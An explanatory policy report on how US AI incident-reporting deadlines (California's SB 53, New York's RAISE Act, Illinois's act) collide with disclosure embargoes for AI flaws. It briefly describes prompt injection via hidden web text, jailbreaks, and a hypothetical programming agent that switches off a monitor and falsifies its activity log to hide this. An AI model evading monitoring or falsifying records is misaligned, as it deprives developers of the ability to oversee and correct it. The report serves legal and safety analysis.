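# Mandatory incident-reporting deadlines and embargoes on disclosing AI flaws

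## How disclosure embargoes and legal reporting deadlines work

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a software weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary programs, and AI companies now use it for AI flaws. An AI flaw is a weakness in an AI model, or in a product built on one, that lets people misuse it or lets it leak data or escape its limits, whether or not anyone has exploited the weakness yet. The embargo is the agreed period of silence between the report and the publication, meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before a fix exists.

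US laws may require a company that has agreed to an embargo to report certain events to a government agency, its investors or the people affected, sometimes within hours. An AI developer can fall under five separate US regimes, each with a different deadline. A company may therefore have promised a researcher to keep a flaw secret and also have to send the authorities a report that touches on it. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the legal deadline starts running during the embargo, whether the filing would reveal an unfixed flaw, who may read the filing, and whether one event triggers several filings that repeat or contradict each other.

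### From private report to publication

An embargo starts when a finder (an academic, a customer, a freelance bug hunter, another company) writes privately to the developer, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it. The developer acknowledges the message and tries to reproduce the flaw. If it succeeds, it builds a fix and delivers it to users. The finder and developer then disclose the flaw publicly, usually with credit to the finder.

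When the person reporting a flaw and the vendor cannot reach each other or cannot agree, a coordinator can step in. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify a report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and plan a publication date. They turn away some valid reports because of low severity or lack of time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a standard interval of 45 days before publication, whether or not a patch exists by then. The center publishes sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

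CERT/CC defends publishing unfixed flaws, despite the apparent help to attackers, because in its experience finders who feel ignored often publish on their own to pressure the vendor when no responsible body will publish. During the embargo, the center generally informs anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

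From 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw and users up to 30 more to install the patch before publishing the details. On November 13, 2026, it abolished the extra 30 days and announced that the 90 would shrink to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made attackers more likely to find the same bug independently. They also let attackers work back from a patch to the bug almost at once, so withholding details for a month after the patch protects nobody. The team now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

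Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details on the last day of the disclosure period, whether the vendor shipped a patch earlier or never ships one. If attackers are using the flaw against users, the period drops to seven days. The team has granted five exceptions in 12 years. It publishes an outline of each case soon after reporting the flaw to the vendor. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Before the deadline, outsiders can learn that a flaw exists and roughly where, but not what it is. A legal filing can disclose just as little if the law allows it.

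### The terms that AI developers set

AI developers both find flaws in other people's software and receive reports about flaws in their own. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the disclosure window for other vendors from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. Like Project Zero, Anthropic reported that other parties were rediscovering the same bugs more often. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress and sets a seven-day window when attackers are exploiting the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timelines.

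It is doubtful that vendors can keep up. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the others had presumably been reported recently, but many of the shorter embargoes may still expire before the flaws are fixed.

Legal deadlines matter more for flaws in the developers' own products, and neither company's terms set an embargo length in days for those flaws. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports, on the platform HackerOne, and refers finders to that platform's general guidelines. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks finders not to tell any third party even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Finders may still report similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI (2025) also aims to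 acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix and promises to keep their reports confidential in return. It begins to discuss a publication date once it has a fix or a "sufficient mitigation" in place. Because these embargoes have no fixed end, a legal deadline of any length can fall within them.

### Why AI flaws do not keep to a schedule

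All these periods are based on the idea that a flaw is a mistake in some lines of code, which a programmer can correct permanently. This is true of some AI flaws, such as a bug in the application around a model. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is different because the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no particular line is wrong. The developer can switch the feature off, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or retrain the model, which takes time and may disrupt other behavior. Retraining and filters usually make the attack succeed less often without making it impossible, and a reworded version may still work. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed therefore has no clear end point.

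Confirming the flaw is also harder, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. OpenAI offers a bounty for attacks in which planted text hijacks an agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf. The behavior must be reproducible at least half of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once.

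Ordinary software already raises a milder form of the problem. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often had to go back and forth with vendors over whether a bug counted as fixed, especially in code that vendors never ship to users. Project Zero stopped making its publication dates depend on whether a bug was fixed. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own servers rather than being shipped to users, so outsiders can probe them but not inspect them. Developers may also prefer one broad repair to many small ones, in which case someone who reports a single flaw has to wait for the broad repair. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a comprehensive fix for a class of flaws that bypassed the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and warned that it would probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates.

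Many AI flaws fall outside the standard terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude jailbreaks from their security programs and ask people to report them through separate channels. OpenAI has since opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found no disclosure channel at 36% of them.

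One flaw can also affect several developers' models at once, because a prompt that defeats one model's safety training often defeats another's. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and others, called for shared infrastructure to pass flaw reports to everyone affected. For the follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, drew on feedback from 49 experts, and built such a tool. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. The finder therefore has to notify each company separately, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, even though publication effectively ends an embargo.

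Their tool sends one standardized report to as many developers, agencies and databases as the finder selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes coordination centers where Meta, for example, would subscribe to every report tagged with the name of a Llama model. A finder can also share different material with different recipients. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, published cleaned-up prompts, while full transcripts went only to affected providers and peer reviewers.

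Wider sharing carries risks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would itself attract attackers. An embargo among many parties also ends once any one of them publishes. Project Zero, for example, publishes immediately once anyone else has. A legal filing can also end an embargo. If one developer must describe a shared flaw in a public document, it exposes its competitors' users along with its own.

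### The five parts of a legal deadline

A legal reporting deadline has a trigger, a starting moment, a length, a recipient, and a rule on whether the filing is public. The trigger is the fact or finding that creates the duty to report, such as an intrusion, a theft of data, or an injury. The starting moment can come after the event itself. A law may count from the day the company discovered the event, had reason to believe it had occurred, or concluded that it was serious enough to report.

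When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on March 1 and concludes on March 20 that it was serious. A 15-day limit that starts at discovery expires on March 16, while a four-day limit that starts at the company's conclusion expires on March 24, so the shorter limit expires later. The starting point can also vary for embargoes. Under CERT/CC's policy, the 45 days run from the initial report, but under its guidance to vendors, they run from the center's first attempt to reach the vendor.

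A mandatory report may go to a state office, a federal agency, investors or the people whose data leaked. An agency may then pass it to other public bodies, which is known as onward sharing, and each additional reader increases the risk that an unfixed flaw will leak. Some reports are public as soon as they are filed, and some are confidential by statute. A third group is not published, but anyone can request these reports unless a public-records exemption applies. A confidential report to a small office may leave an embargo intact in practice, whereas a public report that explains how the attack worked ends it. The effect on an embargo therefore depends heavily on how much technical detail the law requires.

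### Flaws and incidents

Most US reporting laws require companies to report incidents, while embargoes delay the disclosure of flaws. An incident is an event in which harm, intrusion or loss of control has occurred, and a flaw is a weakness that could lead to one. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant email a user's files to a stranger. She tests this only on her own account, and an embargo begins that day. She has found a flaw, so under most US laws no reporting deadline starts. If a criminal uses the same trick on customers on Thursday, the fourth day of the embargo, that is an incident, and a legal deadline may begin for the developer.

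The boundary between a flaw and an incident is less clear than the example suggests. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations". Almost any successful jailbreak by an ordinary user would meet that definition, since it breaks the provider's rules. A law that requires actual injury or intrusion sets a much higher threshold. Someone investigating a flaw can also cause an incident by accident. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it, and to report any data they access inadvertently. Such a report may describe both a flaw and an event that the company is legally required to report.

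The developer is generally responsible for noticing the change. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, not researchers, and none includes a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. A researcher who sees signs of an attack may therefore have no duty to report it, even though the developer, which must report it, may not know about it.

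Exploitation also shortens the embargo, to seven days at Project Zero and Anthropic. This reduces the conflict with legal reporting deadlines, but a deadline of hours or a few days can still expire first. If rediscovery is becoming as common as Anthropic reports, more flaws will turn into incidents before anyone fixes them. Events overtook one embargo in July 2026, during the intrusion involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Outside the United States, some rules require companies to report the flaw itself.

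### Why a private promise yields to a legal duty

An embargo is a promise between private parties, so it does not excuse a developer from filing a report that a statute requires. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that would make a party break the law. Many embargoes are not contracts. OpenAI, for example, states that its outbound policy neither creates a contract nor gives anyone rights. A signed nondisclosure agreement is more binding, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of one before they report a flaw.

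Disclosure policies often contain an exception for legal duties. OpenAI's policy lists several grounds for publishing a flaw, including that "Disclosure is required by law." OpenAI's promise of confidentiality for flaws in its own products refers to that policy, so the exception arguably covers those flaws too. The exception in Anthropic's bounty terms is narrower. The company will not reveal a finder's name or contact details "unless required by lawful legal process, law, or court order". Anthropic hardly needs an exception for the flaw itself, because it asks the finder to keep the flaw confidential without promising to do so itself, and the terms allow it to share details with third parties to get the flaw fixed.

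This type of exception covers only disclosures that the law requires. A duty to send an agency a confidential report does not justify a blog post, and a voluntary tip to an agency is not "required". OpenAI separately reserves the right to inform the US cybersecurity agency CISA and similar bodies without the vendor's consent. Anthropic's terms give the finder no such right, and on a plain reading, a regulator counts as a third party under them.

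A federal rule, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. The text in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* bans enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact, or threatening to enforce one, with a limited exception that mainly protects communications between lawyers and clients. *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements* (2024), by the law firm Cahill, traces the SEC's enforcement from a leading case against the engineering company KBR in 2015, through settlements across several industries, to a new series of actions after a lull. Many companies have rewritten their employee agreements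 in response. Another law firm, BakerHostetler, notes that the Justice Department, the tax authority and other federal agencies have similar rules.

The wording of Rule 21F-17 is not limited to employees, so it could also cover a bug-bounty term that a company used to threaten an outside researcher. However, the rule only protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A flaw in a model is seldom a violation in itself, though a listed company's misleading statement to investors about the flaw might be. A researcher who suspects such a statement may write to the SEC's staff on the first day of an embargo, but the rule gives them no right to publish the flaw.

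## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: confidential reports in 15 days and 72 hours

California and New York have each passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to report certain incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 she signed the final version, which copies much of California's wording. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, also effective on January 1, 2027.

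A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones face fines for failing to. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The number has probably grown since, but the laws still cover few companies.

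### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, and New York copied the definition:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set during training), or alteration or theft of the weights, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
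- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

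Most flaws under embargo meet none of these definitions, and many would not meet them even after an attack. In the earlier example, a criminal uses hidden text on a web page to steal customers' files through an AI assistant. That would be an incident in the ordinary sense, but it would not involve bodily injury. It is also unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, because a person directs the attack. The Institute for Law & AI reads the requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" as excluding human-directed cyberattacks of any size.

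A jailbreak that makes a model give expert advice on biological weapons comes closer, since the list covers such help whether or not a person asks for it. But the jailbreak creates only a risk, and the law requires a report only when harm follows. The Institute points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell Cal OES even about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. A developer can therefore spend months fixing such a jailbreak under embargo without starting either state's deadline.

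The definition doesn't make clear how much harm must occur before an incident is reportable. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion describe the risk, while the incident is "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk, with no stated minimum. Suppose a model attacks a power grid without human direction and could have caused billions of dollars in damage, but engineers stop it after an hour. On a narrow reading, the catastrophic risk never materialized because the harm stayed below the thresholds, while on a broader reading the attack itself was the risk materializing, so any harm it did is reportable.

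An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a wider list of reportable incidents. According to the National Law Review, it included theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a frontier model and "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", and none of these items mentioned injury. A serious jailbreak might well have qualified as a failure of technical controls, so a private email from the person who found it could have started New York's deadline. The 2026 amendment repealed that list.

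SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of an incident, which also includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss. The reporting duty covers such theft only if someone is hurt, so a developer whose weights are copied without harm to anyone has no incident to report to Cal OES, however valuable the weights are.

### When a model deceives its developer

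Deception is the incident type most likely to overlap with an embargo, because it requires no prior injury or damage. The event is the model's own behavior, which an outside researcher may well notice first. For example, a customer's engineer may find that a programming agent switched off a monitor and altered the activity log to hide this. If the engineer reports it privately, they are disclosing an unfixed flaw and, possibly, a critical safety incident in the same email.

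Under the definition, the model must deceive its developer and undermine the developer's controls. This excludes an agent that evades only a customer's monitoring. It also excludes cases where a filter breaks and the model does something harmful without concealing it.

The exclusion for evaluations probably removes the largest group of cases. Safety researchers often build tests to see whether a model will lie to the people overseeing it. If it does, the developer can act on the result but does not have to report it as an incident. But the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its programming ability, the exclusion arguably does not apply. The July 2026 intrusion began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, and Cal OES later ruled on whether the developer had to report it.

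The last condition, a demonstrated and material increase in catastrophic risk, leaves the most room for judgment. One false log entry in a programming task might be trivial, or it might be evidence that the model can defeat the main safeguard on its use in sensitive work. The developer makes the first assessment and has no numerical test to apply. A company that wants to preserve an embargo or avoid attention can find plausible reasons for deciding that the risk has not risen materially.

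Repairing the model does not remove the duty to report. If the deception met the definition of a critical safety incident on Monday, the developer would still have to report it after withdrawing the model on Tuesday, even though it might not yet be able to explain or remove the behavior.

### How 15 days and 72 hours fall within an embargo

The main terms of the three state laws are as follows.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
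|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starting moment | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS office | State emergency agency and attorney general |
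| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Security risks before onward sharing | "shall strongly consider" | "may consider" | "shall strongly consider" |
| First annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

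SB 53 does not define "discovering". *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the RAISE Act's section on incidents, counts the 72 hours from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred "or" from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. It does not specify which moment governs when they differ.

Suppose an engineer sends a developer the altered log on Monday, March 1, 2027, and an embargo begins. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, the developer's staff have matched the log to their own records. A safety committee meets on Tuesday, March 9, and concludes that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. If the staff had grounds for a reasonable belief on March 2, New York's deadline expires at 10 a.m. on Friday, March 5, before the committee has met. Counting from the committee's determination would move the deadline to March 12.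 California's deadline is March 17 if March 2 counts as the day of discovery, or March 24 if March 9 does.

The earlier New York date is safer. If a developer could always wait for a formal determination, it could postpone the deadline by postponing the meeting, and the words about reasonable belief would have no effect. The developer could still argue that, before the committee's analysis, it had reason to believe that the model had lied but not that catastrophic risk had risen. The engineer might argue that the email itself contained enough facts, which would move the deadline up to March 4.

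All these dates are likely to fall within the embargo. Even a 30-day embargo would last until March 31, and embargoes on AI developers' own products often have no fixed end. So reporting deadlines will usually pass before a fix for a deceptive model exists.

From January 2027, a developer active in both states will in practice work to New York's deadline and use California's extra 12 days mainly to write a better second report. But the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a research model that a company builds and runs only in California could fall under SB 53 alone.

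A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An unexploited flaw does not trigger this rule, however dangerous it looks, because a critical safety incident must already exist. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, harm must usually have occurred already, with more harm imminent, though deception is again an exception.

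Lawyers differ in how they describe the effect of a 24-hour disclosure on the longer deadline. Davis Polk writes that New York's timeline "is reduced to 24 hours" in an emergency, which could suggest a single, faster report. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), states that a developer that has gone to the police must still report to the DFS office within 72 hours. Wiley's reading fits the text better, since the two reports go to different recipients and neither duty cancels the other. SB 53 has the same structure, so a cautious developer would file twice in California as well.

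### What a developer has to write down

Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. They do not ask for the prompt that caused the behavior, the steps to reproduce it, or the name of the component that failed. In the engineer's case, an attacker would learn little from a statement such as "While performing a customer's programming task, a model disabled a monitoring tool and falsified a record of its actions."

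The reasons an incident qualifies are harder to keep general. To explain why deception qualifies, the developer must describe a control that the model subverted and say how this raised catastrophic risk. Reporting only that the model "evaded monitoring" may not show that the law applies, but explaining how it did so may tell readers which safeguard to attack. The developer can still name the type of safeguard without describing how the model evaded it.

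Both laws, however, forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban extends beyond public documents. Omitting a working exploit is unlikely to mislead anyone, but calling an unrepaired weakness "resolved" might.

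A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to, so a brief, early report can remain the only one. This helps to preserve an embargo but leaves the agency with a poor record of the incident. A confidentiality exception for disclosures that the law requires, like OpenAI's, does not cover an optional amendment, so a developer with a strict agreement might need the finder's consent before adding technical details. The same applies to reports about AI models below the computing threshold, which SB 53 encourages but does not require.

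The agencies can also learn of an embargoed flaw when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can set a different schedule in California by specifying it in writing, but in New York it needs the office's agreement. If a researcher has privately shown that an internal agent can escape its monitoring, the next assessment may have to take that into account. The summary will probably be general, but it is due whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

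Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The laws let developers remove details from these reports to protect public safety or their own cybersecurity. They must describe the type of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer can therefore release a model during an embargo without publishing the embargoed flaw.

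### Whether the public can obtain the reports

Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and those to the DFS office are exempt from New York's equivalent. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits on public access, and in SB 53 they found that publishing the reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is also the usual argument for an embargo.

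These exemptions do not by themselves forbid an agency from releasing a report voluntarily, or necessarily stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. SB 53 uses the word "confidentially" only for the periodic summaries about internal use, not for incident reports. It requires Cal OES to limit access to reports "related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That limit probably covers an incident inside the company, but the law has no matching rule for an incident involving a product already on sale.

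Both exemptions also apply to a report "of a critical safety incident", and neither explicitly protects mistaken or precautionary reports. If a developer files early as a precaution and then decides that the event did not meet the definition, a journalist who asks for the report could argue that it was never a report of a critical safety incident. An agency would probably resist, since the developer filed it as one.

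A 24-hour disclosure to the police has weaker protection. California exempts reports submitted to Cal OES, and New York exempts reports submitted to the DFS office or passed on by it. Neither exemption covers a disclosure that a developer makes directly to the police. Both states' public-records laws separately allow police to withhold some investigative records, but only under certain conditions. A developer in California could arguably keep the stronger protection by choosing Cal OES, which is an emergency agency, as the suitable authority. But if someone is about to be hurt, the police may be the only appropriate choice.

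The gap matters because the urgent disclosure may be the most detailed. The laws don't specify what it must contain, and officers trying to stop an attack may need to know exactly how the model is being misused. A police force might get the engineer's original log on the first day, while Cal OES gets only a one-paragraph report two weeks later.

A state legislature cannot create an exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act. If Cal OES or the DFS office sends a report to a federal agency, that agency can withhold it from a requester only under a federal exemption, such as the one for confidential business information. New York's rule that the exemption follows a report to "another governmental entity" can bind public bodies subject to New York's own records law, but not federal agencies.

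Within California, the exemption covers a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" and has no separate clause for copies. A copy held by another state agency is arguably still such a report. The exemption is less certain for a copy held by the state legislature, because the legislature operates under a different records law from the one SB 53 names.

### Onward sharing

In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the cybersecurity of a frontier developer. New York's office may share reports with any other governmental entity at its discretion, and it "may consider" the same risks. It must also consider sending each report, as appropriate, to the state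 attorney general, the official who can sue the developer.

California's wording protects an embargo somewhat better, but officials who have strongly considered a risk may still pass the report on. Neither law requires officials to warn the developer first, ask whether a fix exists or tell the recipient when the finder plans to publish. A developer that wants later readers to know about an embargo would have to mention it in the report.

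The listed risks also don't clearly cover flaws shared by several companies' models. If a jailbreak works on all of them, sharing one company's report could expose its competitors and their users. "Cybersecurity of a frontier developer" could be read to include those competitors, and "public safety" might cover their users, but the laws never mention other affected companies. They also don't specifically assign the agencies to warn those companies, something coordinators such as CERT/CC do routinely.

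*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports securely with other states. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may arise from models that companies use internally, which outsiders cannot observe. The broad phrase "other governmental entities" appears to permit such sharing. But each receiving state would apply its own public-records law, so a report sent securely might not stay confidential after it arrived.

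Cal OES must produce annual public summaries with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and may also recommend changes to the law. Both states bar information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or public safety, so the summaries should not describe an unfixed flaw in enough detail for someone to exploit it. Anonymity is less secure because there are so few frontier developers. Even a count of one deception incident in a year could start speculation about which company it was, and researchers might then look for the flaw.

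### Reports by finders and employees

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in both states, and neither law excludes the person who found the flaw. A finder who thinks a company is withholding a deception incident can therefore file without waiting for the company. However, the agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so the finder's report might go unread.

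An outsider who finds a flaw will often lack the facts needed to tell whether it is a reportable incident. They may be able to show that a model falsified a log, but may not know whether the developer was running an evaluation at the time or whether the behavior increased catastrophic risk. The reporting channels are also meant for incidents rather than ordinary flaws that no one has exploited. A report of such a flaw may fall outside the public-records exemption, and attackers could use the flaw if the report were released.

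The exemptions do not distinguish between reports from developers and reports from the public. A finder's report of a genuine critical safety incident, if submitted through the official channel, should therefore receive the same protection as a developer's report. The agencies can share it on the same terms.

Contracts are a greater obstacle, because a report to Cal OES would ordinarily break bug-bounty terms like Anthropic's. The finder cannot claim a legal duty to report, since the law permits members of the public to report but does not require them to. A court might still refuse, on grounds of public policy, to punish someone for warning the authorities about a serious danger, but neither law guarantees this.

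SB 53 gives stronger rights to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that stops them from disclosing information to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The danger need not have caused an incident. A covered employee working on the bioweapons jailbreak could therefore take it to the attorney general during an embargo, although the company has no duty to report it.

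That employee's report is exempt from public-records requests, but the attorney general may pass it on under the same rules as an incident report. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear which employees are covered and notes that the protection generally excludes contractors and the outside companies that evaluate models. Excluding evaluators matters for embargoes because they are well placed to find flaws. According to Davis Polk, the final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own, though the Institute describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's.

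SB 53 also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a federal agency tested a model under a contract that clearly forbade disclosure to state officials, that contract could override the duty to report, but an embargo agreed with a private researcher would not. The RAISE Act has exceptions for academic research at New York universities and a state-backed research consortium, but not for federal contracts.

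### Enforcement and the agencies' preparations

The maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would risk 0.2% of its annual revenue on a first violation, and the largest developers would risk a far smaller share. The fines alone give a developer only a modest reason to break an embargo, though few companies would want the publicity of a lawsuit for hiding an incident.

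Cal OES has set up a secure portal for developers and the public. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, it invites both groups to "confidentially submit" incident reports, which goes further than the statute's wording. The page does not explain when an incident counts as discovered or how to report an unfixed flaw. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to settle these questions by writing rules, only the power to choose federal standards that companies may follow instead. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Cal OES also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior after an incident.

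New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is newer but has wider powers. In September 2026, it had just made its first full-time appointment (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its online portal on November 10 so that large frontier developers could register by January 1 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

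The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including "post-critical safety incident information" and "sharing plans and protocols". A rule could, for example, require a technical account of each incident after 60 days, so developers could no longer leave a brief first report as it stands. A rule could also support embargoes by letting developers mark a flaw as unfixed and restricting who may read that part of the report. Any such rule would have to go through public comment.

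*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. It also urges the state to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Fuller reports would make the system more useful, but they would also put details of more unfixed flaws in government files. When triaging reports, Cal OES could reduce that danger by separating the technical details from the summary and sending most recipients only the summary. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Cal OES.

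### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act has the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as New York's law. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot argue that it was waiting for a formal determination. In the engineer's case, Illinois's deadline would be March 5.

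Each report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so the official who can sue the developer always gets a copy. New York's office decides case by case whether to send one. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts reports to either office from the state's Freedom of Information Act. As in the other two states, the exemption does not mention a 24-hour disclosure to the police. Like California's law, the bill requires officials to "strongly consider" security risks before sharing a report further, and it makes amendments optional.

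In Illinois, auditors may also see embargoed flaws. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting date for the duty to publish a safety framework. The engrossed text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, so an auditor checking how a company responds to incidents could ask for its file on an embargoed flaw. The developer may require the auditor to read such material on its premises, forbid copying and impose confidentiality. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but can remove details that would endanger its cybersecurity or public safety.

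## CIRCIA: a 72-hour federal report with strong confidentiality, not yet in force

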